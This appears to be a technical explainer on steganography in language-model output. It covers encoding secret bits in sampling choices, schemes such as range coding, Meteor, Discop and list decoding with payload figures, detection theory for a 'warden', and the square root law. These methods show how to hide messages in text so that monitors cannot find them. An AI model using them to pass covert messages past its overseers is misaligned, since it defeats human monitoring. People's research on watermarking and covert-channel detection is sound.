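# Hidden signals in AI-generated text: how much can be hidden, how easily it is found, and what it costs in quality

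## Hidden signals in generated text: payload, detectability and quality

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that only the intended reader knows it is there. With encryption, outsiders cannot read the message, but they can see that someone has sent one, and a censor can block it. People have long hidden messages in letters, pictures and sound recordings, and can now also hide them in text from a language model. The model makes a random choice at almost every word, and a sender who controls those choices can encode information in them. The same choices can hold a watermark, a statistical mark that lets the holder of a secret key recognise the model's text. They can also serve as a covert channel, a route for information that the system was never meant to pass on.

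Hidden signals in generated text can be compared by how many bits the text carries (its payload), how much text someone needs to detect them, and how hiding them affects the quality of the writing.

### The prisoners' problem

The standard scenario for hidden communication dates from 1983, when Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories described two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who want to plan an escape from separate cells. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will end the correspondence if he finds anything suspicious. Alice, the sender, has to hide her message to Bob, the receiver, in letters that look innocent to the warden. In most versions, Alice and Bob share a secret key, and the warden knows their method but not the key.

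*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) traces the problem of hidden signals to schemes for verifying a nuclear test ban, in which the host of a communication channel had to be able to decrypt each message and confirm that it held only the agreed data. If two different ciphertexts decrypt to the same message, the host finds exactly what he expects, but the receiver learns one extra bit from which of the two arrived. Simmons found a much larger channel in digital signatures. Some signature schemes require the signer to pick a new random number for each signature. A signer who replaces that number with a hidden message still produces a valid signature, and a receiver who knows the signer's secret can recover the message. In the two schemes Simmons examined, about a third of the transmitted bits could be used this way. A language model also uses random numbers when it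 generates text, so messages can be hidden in its output by the same method.

Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, call a warden passive if he only reads the messages, and active if he also alters them to disrupt any hidden signal. Postal censors in the Second World War were often active. Some deleted innocent-looking sentences at random, as Hopper, Langford and von Ahn recount in *Provably Secure Steganography*. If the warden is active, a hidden signal must also be robust, meaning that it survives editing.

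### Where a language model has room for a signal

A language model generates text one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A sampler draws one token from this distribution and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

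The sampler needs a random number to choose each token. The token probabilities can be laid end to end along a line from 0 to 1, and the sampler picks a point on the line and takes the token whose stretch contains it. On a computer, the points come from a pseudo-random generator, and a single starting number, the seed, fixes the whole series. Nothing in the finished text shows how the sampler got its points. Alice can replace them with the bits of an encrypted message, which look just as random, and Bob can recover the bits from the tokens by running the same model on the same prompt. A model makes a choice at every token it generates. Earlier methods mostly edited an existing text, for instance by swapping synonyms, and Yan and colleagues note that few words allow such a swap.

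How much room each choice offers depends on how uncertain the model is, and the measure of that is entropy. For token probabilities p, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy limits how many secret bits a model's token choices can carry on average without changing the model's probabilities. If four tokens each have a probability of 25%, the entropy is 2 bits, and two secret bits are exactly enough to select one of the four. If one token has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy drops to 0.24 bits, and the most likely token conveys only 0.04 bits when it appears. A model completing "the capital of France is" has almost no choice of next token, so almost nothing can be hidden there.

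Real text mixes both situations. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) measured the next-token entropy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on web documents. The values varied widely, and a non-negligible number of contexts were above 5, which is at least as much freedom as an even choice among 32 tokens. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) converts entropy into a "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens at an average step, and finds that alignment, the training that turns a raw model into a well-behaved assistant, reduces it. A chat assistant therefore has less room per token for hidden data than the raw model it was trained from.

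### Measuring payload and quality

Payload is usually measured in bits per token, the length of the hidden message divided by the number of tokens that carry it. A 40-byte message is 320 bits, so it takes 160 tokens, a long paragraph, at 2 bits per token and 1,280 tokens at 0.25 bits per token. Testing a method on an unpredictable model or with an open-ended prompt inflates this figure, so Yan and colleagues also define entropy utilisation, the payload divided by the total entropy of the distributions the tokens came from. A method that hides 1 bit per token where the entropy is 2 bits per token uses half of what is available.

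Quality is harder to measure. The most common automatic measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token that a second model assigns to the text. A perplexity of 4 means that the second model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores usually count as better, but they can mislead. A sampler that always took the most probable token would score very well and produce text that no ordinary sampler produces. The survey describes a conflict between looking natural to a reader and matching the statistics of normal text, so some researchers report the difference in perplexity between marked and unmarked text instead of the absolute score.

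Human preference is the more direct test of quality. People rate the text for fluency, naturalness or logic, or pick the better of two versions, and a language model can stand in as the judge. Yan and colleagues find that most papers in the field still lack such ratings. Task scores measure correctness, such as the share of mathematics problems a model solves, or of its programs that pass their tests, with and without the signal. They can catch errors that the other measures miss, because a wrong digit in a fluent answer barely changes perplexity and a casual reader may overlook it.

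None of these measures establishes whether a warden can find the signal, because a text may read well and still have word frequencies that reveal it.

### How much text a detector needs

A warden can flag an innocent text or miss a hidden message. The share of innocent texts he flags is his false-positive rate. Papers on detection often report accuracy or similar scores on test sets in which half the texts hide a message, and Yan and colleagues point out that these scores suit such balanced samples. Real traffic is not balanced. If ten texts in a million hide something, a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 produces about a thousand false alarms and at most ten correct detections.

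Total variation distance is one of two quantities that describe how well any test can detect a hidden signal. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions, and it equals the largest gap any test can achieve between its detection rate and its false-positive rate. Suppose an unmarked model picks between two tokens at 50% each, and a hidden signal shifts the odds to 57% and 43%. The total variation distance is then 0.07. A warden who sees one token and flags the favoured one catches 57% of marked cases but also flags 50% of unmarked ones, so the test is useless. The bias becomes visible over many tokens, but there is no simple way to add up total variation across them.

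Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, does. For a marked distribution P and an innocent distribution Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q)

This is the average, over marked text, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The ratio is how many times more probable the observed token is with the signal than without it. Natural logarithms give a result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The shift from 50/50 to 57/43 comes to just under 0.01 nats.

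The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The likelihood ratio is therefore also a product, and its logarithm is a sum. So if the divergence is d at each token, a text of n tokens has a total divergence of n × d.

A rule for the length of text follows. Let the warden multiply up the likelihood ratio token by token and raise the alarm when it reaches 1,000. On innocent text the ratio always has an average of 1, so it can get as high as 1,000 in at most one innocent text in 1,000. More generally, a threshold of 1/α holds the false-positive rate to α. The watermark test in *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) stops at this same threshold, and the growth rate of the logarithm of its evidence governs how well it detects. On marked text the logarithm of the likelihood ratio climbs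 by d per token on average, so the warden needs roughly

n ≈ ln(1/α) / d

tokens. At 0.01 nats per token and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, that is 6.9 / 0.01, or about 690 tokens, perhaps a page of prose.

Halving the divergence doubles the text required. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million also only doubles it. The rule gives a typical figure, and the amount needed varies by chance from text to text. In the 57/43 example, a warden who wants to catch 95% of marked texts with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 needs about 1,100 tokens. The rule also assumes that he can compute both probabilities exactly, which favors him.

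### Two definitions of security

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's job as a choice between two hypotheses and defined security by divergence. A system is ε-secure if D(C‖S) ≤ ε, where C is the distribution of innocent covertexts and S is the distribution of texts with hidden messages. If the divergence is zero, the system is perfectly secure and the warden can only guess. This measure is useful because it limits how well any detector can perform, as Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Information Forensics and Security*. For example, a warden who must never accuse an innocent prisoner will miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^−ε, which is 93% at ε = 0.1 bits.

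Cachin's divergence takes the two distributions in the opposite order from the divergence in the sample-size rule. By Stein's lemma, it determines how fast misses decline as text accumulates for a fixed false-alarm rate, whereas the sample-size rule concerns how fast false alarms decline. For slight distortions the two divergences are nearly equal (0.0099 and 0.0098 nats in the 57/43 case), so the choice between them seldom matters in practice.

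For long sequences, Cachin also used a looser definition, under which a system is perfectly secure if the divergence per symbol tends to zero. Wang and Moulin objected that the total divergence can still grow, only more slowly than the text, and the warden's chance of error then falls to zero. They rightly called the name misleading, since detection depends on the total. This is also why the payload of an imperfect scheme can grow only with the square root of the amount sent.

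The second definition limits the warden's computing power. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn framed it as a game in 2002. The warden faces a black box that returns either texts with hidden messages or ordinary ones. He studies as many as he has time for, then says which kind of box it is. His advantage is the difference between the probability that he says "hidden" when the texts contain hidden messages and when they don't. The system is secure if every warden with a realistic amount of computing time has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than any fixed inverse power of the key length. The 2009 journal version, by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford and also titled *Provably Secure Steganography*, specifies that the warden knows the method, the distribution of innocent messages and the history of the correspondence, and even chooses the messages that Alice hides. The only things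 he doesn't know are the key and which kind of box he faces.

A scheme with a short key can fail Cachin's definition badly and still meet the computational one. Suppose Alice stretches a 128-bit key into a million pseudo-random bits and uses them to disguise her message. A warden who knows the message and has unlimited time could try every key and find the match, so the scheme fails Cachin's test. Trying every key is computationally infeasible, so the scheme can still pass the computational test. A small divergence therefore protects Alice against any warden, but a large one shows only that some detector exists, and it may be infeasible to run.

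Both definitions depend on an accurate description of innocent text. Cachin noted that if innocent messages were strings of random bits, a perfectly encrypted message would be perfectly hidden, "but no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption!" Yan and colleagues criticize provably secure methods for matching a language model's output when a real warden may expect letters from a person. In current experiments, the text also tends to break off as soon as the hidden message ends, which anyone can spot without statistics.

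### Who is reading

Whether a hidden signal is detectable depends on the reader. The same text can contain a great deal of evidence for one reader and none for another, depending on what each has access to.

A reader with both the model and the key can detect a keyed watermark most easily. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) shows that for this reader the divergence per token equals the entropy of the next-token distribution, whatever the watermarking scheme. When the key determines the next token, for example, unmarked text would have contained that token with its ordinary probability p. Each match therefore gives ln(1/p) of evidence, and the average of ln(1/p) is the entropy. At 1 nat of entropy per token, the sample-size rule gives 7 tokens for a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. If the watermark preserves the model's distribution for anyone without the key, the divergence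 for a warden who lacks the key is zero, and the warden cannot detect the watermark in text of any length.

Someone who has only the key cannot compute the model's probabilities p, but can still test whether the tokens depend on the random numbers that the key generates. Text without a hidden signal should show no such dependence. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026) requires the test's assumptions about such text to hold without any knowledge of the model's probabilities, so that the false-positive rate is accurate no matter who wrote the text. Each token then provides weaker evidence. Some detectors try to recover part of the lost evidence by using probabilities from a smaller model.

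In both security definitions, the warden has the model but not the key. Real monitors often have less information, because they may not know the prompt, the sampler's settings or even which model wrote the text, so they rely on classifiers trained on examples.

In principle, anyone with the sampler's seed, the model and the prompt can rerun the generation and predict every token of an honest output, so even one substituted token stands out. However, Yan and colleagues cite evidence that hosted models' probabilities vary between runs, even for the same prompt, so a reader with the seed has to allow for some innocent mismatches.

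## Secret messages coded into a language model's random choices

An encrypted message can replace the sampler's random numbers without changing the model's probabilities. Such a scheme is distribution-preserving if every token keeps exactly the probability the model gave it.

### Narrowing an interval

Suppose Alice wants to send the four bits 1000, which is the number 8 in binary. Four bits can stand for any whole number from 0 to 15, so she and Bob start with the interval from 0 to 16. Alice divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Each token's stretch includes its lower end but not its upper end. She writes the token whose stretch contains 8 and keeps only that stretch. Then she gets the model's probabilities for the next token and divides the remaining stretch the same way.

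| Step | Candidates and their stretches | Token | Interval left | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 50% (0–8), A 25% (8–12), My 25% (12–16) | A | 8–12 | 4 |
| 2 | dog 50% (8–10), cat 25% (10–11), bird 25% (11–12) | dog | 8–10 | 2 |
| 3 | barked 50% (8–9), slept 25% (9–9.5), ran 25% (9.5–10) | barked | 8–9 | 1 |

After "A dog barked", the interval contains only one whole number, 8. Bob runs the same model on the text, retraces the intervals and reads off the message.

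The procedure runs range coding, a data-compression method from 1979, in reverse. Alice in effect decompresses her message into text, and Bob compresses the text back into the message. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) describes a hiding scheme that is based on range coding and treats the whole message as one large number.

On its own, range coding distorts the probabilities. After "A dog", Alice could only be sending 8, which leads to "barked", or 9, which leads to "slept". "Ran" never appears, although the model gives it a probability of 25%, and "slept" appears half the time instead of a quarter. A longer message starts with a much wider interval, so the mismatch is slight at first and grows as the interval shrinks. For a 16-bit message and a first token with a probability of 65%, Yan and Murawaki count 42,599 suitable numbers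 out of 65,536, just over 65%.

### Rotating the number with a shared key

Alice can fix this by moving her number a random amount before each token. She and Bob feed their shared key to a pseudo-random generator, which produces a new fraction between 0 and 1 at every step. Alice shifts her number forward by that fraction of the current interval's width, wrapping round to the start if it passes the end.

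In step 3, assuming for simplicity that the earlier fractions were zero, the interval runs from 8 to 10. If the fraction is 0.85, Alice moves her number forward by 1.7, from 8 to 9.7, and writes "ran". All fractions are equally likely, so the shifted number is equally likely to land anywhere between 8 and 10, wherever it started. It lands on "barked" 50% of the time and on "slept" and "ran" 25% each, matching the model's probabilities. In general, a token with probability p takes up a share p of the interval, and a point placed uniformly at random falls there with probability p. The KL divergence is therefore zero at every step.

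Bob undoes the shifts in reverse order. He starts at 9.75, the middle of the final interval, subtracts 1.7 to get 8.05, and rounds to 8.

In exact arithmetic, one random shift at the start would be enough, because a point that is equally likely to fall anywhere in the whole interval is also equally likely to fall anywhere in the part that remains. But a computer's random fraction has a limited number of digits, and narrowing the interval uses them up, so new fractions are needed to replenish them. New fractions also keep a repeated message from revealing the scheme. Without rotation, the number and the prompt determine the whole text, so sending the same number twice from the same prompt produces the same text twice. The warden in the security game of Hopper and colleagues chooses the messages, so he could ask for a repeat. For the same reason, Alice and Bob should never restart the generator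 between messages.

The divergence is zero when the fractions are truly random, but here a pseudorandom generator produces them from a key, so the guarantee is computational. Anyone who could efficiently tell Alice's text from ordinary output could also tell the generator's output from true randomness, which is infeasible with a good generator. In their proof, Yan and Murawaki compare her text with ordinary output of the same length, so the proof does not cover the clue left when the text breaks off at the end of the message.

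### Why the payload approaches the entropy

Each token multiplies the width of the interval by the token's probability. A message of n bits starts with a width of 2ⁿ, so after t tokens the width is

2ⁿ × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t

In the example, this is 16 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1. A width of 1 or less is enough to settle the message. Taking logarithms, Alice is done at the latest when

−log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − … − log₂ p_t ≥ n

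Each term is the information in one token, and its average is the entropy H. A message of n bits therefore takes about n/H tokens, so the payload is about H bits per token. The last token usually carries more information than is left in the message, but this loss matters less as messages get longer. Yan and Murawaki do not prove this approximation rigorously but support it with measurements.

Many earlier schemes embed fewer bits than the entropy allows because they deliver only whole bits at each token. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting-Merging*, point out that a receiver who decodes token by token can extract at most −log₂ p bits, rounded down, from a token with probability p. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. The most likely token contains 0.74 bits of information but delivers none, and the other two contain 2.32 bits each but deliver only two bits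 each. The average is 0.8 bits per token, although the entropy is 1.37. A scheme can keep the fractional bits by carrying an interval over from token to token. Bai and colleagues do this with their own keyed shift, but their scheme embeds nothing at a token when the shift splits that token's part of the interval across the interval's two ends.

### Four earlier schemes

Meteor, which Gabriel Kaptchuk and colleagues published in 2021, masks the next part of the message with bits from the key and reads the result as a point on a line from 0 to 1. The token whose stretch of the line contains that point comes next in the text. If all points in that stretch begin with the same binary digits, Bob receives those digits when he sees the token. Alice then masks the rest of the message with new bits from the key, which throws away any partial information about it. A token with a probability above 50%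 always straddles the midpoint of the line, where the first digit changes, so Bob receives no digits from it. A variant sorts the tokens to make shared digits more common.

Discop, by Jinyang Ding and colleagues (2023), uses shifted copies of the distribution. With two copies, the key supplies a random point r, and Alice looks up the tokens at r and at r + ½, wrapping round at 1. Her choice between them carries one bit if the tokens differ and nothing if they are the same. More copies allow more bits, but a dominant token fills most of every copy, so in the long run the payload per token cannot exceed −log₂ of the dominant token's probability. If one token has a probability of 90% and ten others have 1% each, the entropy is 0.80 bits but this limit is only 0.15 bits. A second version of Discop recovers most of the loss by breaking each choice into a tree of two-way choices.

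SparSamp (Yaofei Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits the message into blocks and combines each block with a keyed random number to get a sampling point. Different blocks give different points, spaced widely so that few of them fall on the same token. Bob eliminates candidate blocks token by token until one remains. Alice can't start the next block until then, which wastes a little entropy.

iMEC, by Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023), starts from a general question: how closely can text and message depend on each other if each, taken alone, must keep its own distribution? A joint distribution that respects both is called a coupling. The information that the text T gives about the message M is

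I(M;T) = H(M) + H(T) − H(M,T)

The first two terms are fixed, so the best coupling has the lowest joint entropy H(M,T). Suppose the message is one random bit and the model gives token A 60% and token B 40%. To send a 0, Alice always writes A. To send a 1, she writes B 80% of the time and A otherwise. Overall, A still appears 60% of the time. If Bob sees B, he knows the bit is 1. If he sees A, a 0 is five times as likely as a 1. On average he learns 0.61 bits about the message, out of a possible 0.97.

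Finding the minimum entropy coupling exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (Sokota et al., 2024) cites fast approximations that come within about 0.53 bits of the minimum. iMEC applies one of these repeatedly. At each token, it couples the part of the message Bob is least certain about with the next-token distribution, then updates his probabilities, which never reach complete certainty. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (Pang and Bai, 2025) found that iMEC recovered between 84% and 99.9% of the bits correctly, depending on the model and the task, and took more than three seconds per token, compared with about 0.03 for ordinary sampling. At the lower recovery rates, an encrypted message would be garbled unless Alice added error correction.

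### Measurements on three older models

Yan and Murawaki compared these schemes on the open models GPT-2, OPT-1.3b and Llama-2-7b. For each model and scheme, they generated 1,000 texts. Each text continued the first ten words of a passage from the web and carried a random 128-bit message. They left the whole vocabulary available and set the temperature to 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

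| Scheme | GPT-2, bits per token | Share of entropy | Llama-2-7b, bits per token | Share of entropy | Divergence on GPT-2, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range coding with rotation | 5.93 | 99.98% | 3.57 | 101.41% | 0 |
| SparSamp | 5.74 | 96.76% | 3.38 | 98.12% | 0 |
| Discop, tree version | 5.58 | 95.17% | 3.33 | 95.72% | 0 |
| Meteor, sorted | 4.77 | 82.08% | 2.89 | 81.84% | 0.041 |
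| Meteor | 4.17 | 71.96% | 2.42 | 69.14% | 0.042 |
| iMEC | 4.16 | 71.44% | 2.48 | 72.35% | 0 |
| Discop | 2.31 | 39.31% | 1.50 | 42.99% | 0 |

On OPT-1.3b, range coding carried 4.70 bits per token, or 100.67% of the entropy. Yan and Murawaki attribute values above 100% to chance in a finite sample. The share stayed close to 100% for messages from 32 to 8,192 bits. Range coding took less than a tenth of a second to hide 128 bits on GPT-2 and about a second on Llama-2-7b, where SparSamp was roughly twice as fast.

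Classifiers and human judges both detected hidden messages at close to chance. Yan and Murawaki trained three classifiers, versions of the language models BERT and RoBERTa, on pairs of equal-length texts, one with a message and one without. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 47.7% to 52.6% across the three generating models. Three people who judged 250 texts of each kind scored between 46.6% and 50.6%. The texts with messages had a median perplexity of 82.8 on GPT-2, close to the 81.1 of ordinary samples.

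The proof is much stronger evidence than these tests, which could only have caught a large error. A 128-bit message fills about 22 GPT-2 tokens, which is too little text to provide much evidence even when a scheme is flawed. A score near 50% also doesn't mean that the texts read well, because a scheme that copies the model's distribution exactly also copies its faults. One GPT-2 sample contains the phrase "all of those sensors scanned at the bottom of the computer", and the ordinary sample next to it is no more coherent.

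Meteor can have both a proof of computational security and a nonzero divergence because the two concern different things. The proof relies on the mask. A warden who cannot tell the keyed mask from random bits also cannot tell text made with the mask from text made with random bits. Yan and Murawaki's divergence figure concerns rounding, since it compares the model's probabilities with those that remain after the program has turned them into binary intervals of limited precision.

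Still, the two results cannot both hold for the same program measured against the model's exact probabilities. At a divergence of 0.042 bits (0.029 nats) per token, the sample-size rule implies that the warden needs about 240 tokens for a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, and the warden can easily compute the likelihood ratio. The proof must therefore either treat the rounded probabilities as the innocent ones or assume the rounding is too fine to matter. According to Pang and Bai's 2025 paper, Meteor often works with 32 or 64 message bits at a time. Rounding at 32 bits would cause a divergence far smaller than 0.042 bits per token, so that figure probably reflects the tested program more than Meteor's design.

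### Less room in chat models

GPT-2 at these settings is unusually unpredictable. Its entropy of 5.93 bits per token is equivalent to choosing among about 60 equally likely tokens. The entropy is high because the prompt, ten words of a web page, allows many topics, and because GPT-2 is a small, early model with no training as an assistant. Chat models have lower entropy, which hurts inefficient schemes most. Meteor, for example, guarantees a minimum of (H − 1)/2 bits per token, where H is the entropy, so it guarantees nothing when H is below 1.

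Pang and Bai (2026) designed a scheme for this situation in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*. Alice and Bob begin with a list of all 20-bit strings, about a million candidates for the start of the message. For each candidate, they draw a token from the model's distribution using random numbers from their shared key, so both get the same draws. Alice writes the token drawn for the true candidate, and Bob crosses out every candidate with a different token.

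If the token had a probability of 50%, about half the candidates stay on the list and Bob gains one bit. If it had a probability of 97%, he crosses out only about 3% of them, but these small gains add up. Whenever the list shrinks to half its maximum size or less, Alice and Bob both replace each candidate with two longer ones, one with a 0 added and one with a 1, to cover the next bit of the message. At the end, Bob uses a 20-bit check string from the key to identify the true message, with a calculated chance of error below one in a million. Alice always draws her tokens from the model's own distribution, so their probabilities do not change.

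Pang and Bai tested list decoding on versions of Mistral v0.3, Qwen2 and Llama 3 with about 7 billion parameters, again at temperature 1 and with the whole vocabulary. The prompts were chatbot-style instructions. The payloads were 0.79, 1.60 and 0.67 bits per token respectively, or 98% to 99% of the information in the texts. Two of the payloads slightly exceed the paper's listed average entropy, so the last digit is unreliable. On Llama 3, SparSamp carried 0.63 bits per token, Meteor 0.36 and the simple version of Discop 0.34.

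A 128-bit message takes up 22 tokens of text from GPT-2, about 80 from Qwen2, 160 from Mistral and 190 from Llama 3.

The task matters about as much as the model. In 2025 experiments, Pang and Bai used a closely related scheme with a shorter list to test the same three model families on answering questions and writing informal Chinese social-media text.

| Model | List decoding, chatbot instructions | Shorter list, questions | Shorter list, Chinese social media |
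|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.79 | 0.90 | 2.04 |
| Qwen2 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 3.49 |
| Llama 3 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1.26 |

All figures are in bits per token. Social-media text roughly doubled the payload for each model because the entropy roughly doubled. A sender who can choose the subject can therefore increase the payload more with an open-ended prompt than with a better coding scheme.

These are small models from 2024. Text from the leading assistants of 2026 may be able to hold either more or less hidden data, but outsiders cannot easily measure how much because many providers do not release their models' token probabilities.

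### What Alice and Bob must share

With range coding, Bob needs the same model, prompt, key and sampling settings as Alice, and he must know the length of the message in advance. He also needs her text exactly as she wrote it. If someone changes one word, Bob follows the wrong stretch from there on, and the model's later distributions also change. Schemes that survive editing have to use part of their payload for redundancy.

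With a fixed prompt, Alice can write about only one subject. If she changes the prompt between messages, she has to tell Bob the new one, and Yan and colleagues point out that this opens a second channel she must also protect.

Access to the model's probabilities is less essential. The scheme in Pang and Bai's 2025 paper needs only an interface that accepts a seed and returns a token. For each candidate on their list, Alice and Bob request one token using that candidate's own seed. Generation also runs until the model ends the text, so it doesn't break off mid-sentence. However, the scheme can require many queries. The list in the main tests held up to 512 candidates, which could mean 512 requests to a commercial provider for every token of text.

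### When Bob splits the text differently

Alice generates tokens but sends plain text, which Bob has to split into tokens again. The same text can often be split in several ways. If Alice's model produced "light" and then "house", Bob's tokenizer may turn "lighthouse" into a single token. He then looks up a stretch that Alice never used, and everything he decodes after that point is unreliable.

Alice could decode her own text before sending it and start again if the result is wrong. But because she discards the texts that fail, those she sends no longer exactly follow the model's distribution. Several other remedies also change the distribution. One early method removes tokens that begin with another candidate token, which leaves only one way to split the text into tokens but changes their probabilities.

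SyncPool, a 2025 method by Yuang Qi and colleagues, avoids the distortion. It groups all tokens that could be confused with one another into pools. The message selects a pool, and random numbers from the shared key select the token within it. The probabilities stay exact and Bob always splits the text correctly, but choices within a pool carry no message. According to Yan and colleagues, SyncPool's payload falls to zero when it must use the whole vocabulary. A newer method, ReTokSync, sends a correction only when an ambiguity arises. It preserves the distribution but does not guarantee correct decoding.

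This qualifies the 5.93 bits per token that Yan and Murawaki measured on GPT-2 over the whole vocabulary. They say tokenization fixes can be added to their scheme, but with SyncPool at the same setting, Alice could send no hidden bits. She has to accept a smaller vocabulary, some distortion or occasional failures.

### When the probabilities differ slightly

The same model can compute slightly different probabilities on different hardware, which hardly matters to an ordinary user but can prevent Bob from decoding the message. Range coding is especially fragile because it encodes the whole message as one number.

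Suppose Bob's probability for the first token differs from Alice's by one part in ten million. A 128-bit message starts with an interval about 3 × 10³⁸ wide, so the edge of the first stretch can move by about 3 × 10³¹, but Bob needs to locate the number to within one half. He recovers at most about the first 24 bits, and the rest are noise. Even with identical hardware, Yan and Murawaki had to do the interval arithmetic with extra digits, because the standard number format was too imprecise for correct decoding.

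A scheme that decodes each token separately is better at tolerating small numerical differences between Alice's and Bob's computations. In Discop, Bob makes an error only if one of the random points falls in the gap between his boundary and Alice's, which seldom happens when the gap is a ten-millionth of the line. Range coding carries the interval through the whole text, which adds the last few percent of payload but also carries every numerical error forward. On a hosted model, where Alice and Bob do not control the hardware, a less efficient scheme may deliver more messages intact.

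## Hidden messages that change the text's statistics

A scheme that changes the model's probabilities, even slightly, leaves some evidence in every token. This evidence adds up, so to keep the risk of detection fixed, a sender must hide less per token as the text gets longer. Under this square root law, the total she can hide grows only with the square root of the text's length, so a text four times as long can hide twice as much.

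### Why a square root

Suppose hiding a message changes a token's probability from p to p + ec. Here e is the overall size of the shift, and c is the token's share of it, positive or negative. The new probabilities still add up to 1, so the values of c add up to zero. For small e, the divergence per token is

D ≈ −e Σ c + (e²/2) Σ c²/p

The first sum is zero, so only the e² term remains. For two equally likely tokens, D is about 2e². The earlier shift from 50/50 to 57/43 has e = 0.07, so D is about 0.0098 nats. Because D scales with e², a shift one tenth as large leaves about one hundredth of the evidence.

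Over n tokens, the total divergence is proportional to ne². To keep it fixed as n grows, Alice has to make e proportional to 1/√n. If the number of bits she hides per token is proportional to e, her total payload is proportional to n × 1/√n = √n.

Payload and shift are proportional when Alice hides more by tampering with more of the text. Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, proves the law for a simple case of this kind. The innocent text is a string of independent binary symbols, each a 1 with probability p. Alice replaces a share β of them with message bits, which are 1 with probability q. The total divergence is then about

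nβ²(q − p)² / (2p(1 − p))

Suppose 40% of innocent symbols are 1s, and Alice's message is encrypted, so half of its bits are 1s. She accepts a total divergence of 0.02 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits any detector's detection rate to 10 percentage points above its false-positive rate.

| Symbols in the text | Share Alice can replace | Hidden bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.98% | 98 |
| 40,000 | 0.49% | 196 |
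| 1,000,000 | 0.098% | 980 |

The first 10,000 symbols have room for 98 bits, but the next 10,000 add only about 41. Starting a new letter doesn't reset the limit, because the warden can pool the evidence from all the letters. For an imperfect scheme, a rate in bits per token is therefore of little use for judging safety unless the total length is also known.

If Alice instead always replaces 1% of the symbols, the warden can catch her just by counting 1s, if the text is long enough. In 10,000 symbols he finds about 10 extra 1s, well within the normal random variation of about 49. In 100 million symbols he finds about 100,000 extra, far more than the normal variation of about 4,900.

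Alice can hide somewhat more if the positions of her changes also carry information. There are about 2⁷⁹⁰ ways to choose 98 positions out of 10,000, so the choice alone could convey up to about 790 bits. Filler shows that the best codes of this type raise the payload from the order of √n to √n × log n, which is still a shrinking fraction of the text as the text gets longer.

Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, points out that the law holds only if the key's length grows at least in proportion to the message's length. With a shorter key, Alice has too few sets of positions to choose from, so an accurate detector exists even at payloads the law would otherwise allow.

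### Tests on photographs

The main experiments used photographs, in which a sender hides bits by slightly changing the stored numbers. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), by Andrew Ker and colleagues, tested four detection methods across a range of payloads and image sizes, and found close agreement with the law. In one test, whose result Filler reproduces, they looked for the largest payload that kept a detector's error rate at 10% or 25% in JPEG images of different sizes. Plotting payload against image size on logarithmic axes gave straight lines with slopes of 0.53 and 0.54. An exact square root would give 0.5, and a payload proportional to size would give 1. At the measured slopes, an image four times as large carried about 2.1 times the payload.

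In *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, Vlasov (2019) repeated the JPEG experiments with newer tools. The hiding method concentrated its changes in busy parts of an image, such as a street, where they are harder to detect than in a clear sky. The detector used 22,510 statistical features, up from 274 in 2008. Vlasov tested it on 9,539 pictures from one camera and 10,000 from a standard research collection, each cropped to several sizes.

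A payload of fixed size was harder to detect in larger images, while one that grew in proportion to the number of pixels was easier to detect. Detection stayed roughly level when the payload grew with the square root of the number of pixels, and was even steadier with the extra logarithmic factor. Vlasov ran the classifier only once for each combination of settings, so the small difference between these last two growth rates is less certain than the overall pattern.

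The law applies to covers of the same kind, but real covers vary. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) reports that the law is not usable as it stands, because a uniform image is much less secure than a textured one. *Payload Scaling for Adaptive Steganography* found the expected scaling when its images were carefully cropped to keep the same mix of easy and hard places to hide data. Text probably has the same problem, so adding three pages of legal boilerplate to a page of dialogue would not double the amount of data Alice can safely hide.

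The proofs also assume a simpler cover than real text. Filler extends the law from independent symbols to Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before it, but words in a text can depend on something said pages earlier. The part of the argument that shows Alice is safe still holds for such text, because the divergences of successive tokens add up no matter how far back the dependence reaches.

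### Perfectly secure codes

The square root law applies only if hiding a message shifts the text's distribution. Wang and Moulin's codes leave the distribution unchanged, so the payload can grow in proportion to the text's length.

If Alice may write whatever she likes and the warden only reads, the capacity equals the entropy of innocent text. When each symbol has a 40% probability of being 1, the capacity is 0.97 bits per symbol, so a million symbols can carry about 971,000 hidden bits, compared with 980 bits in the imperfect scheme above.

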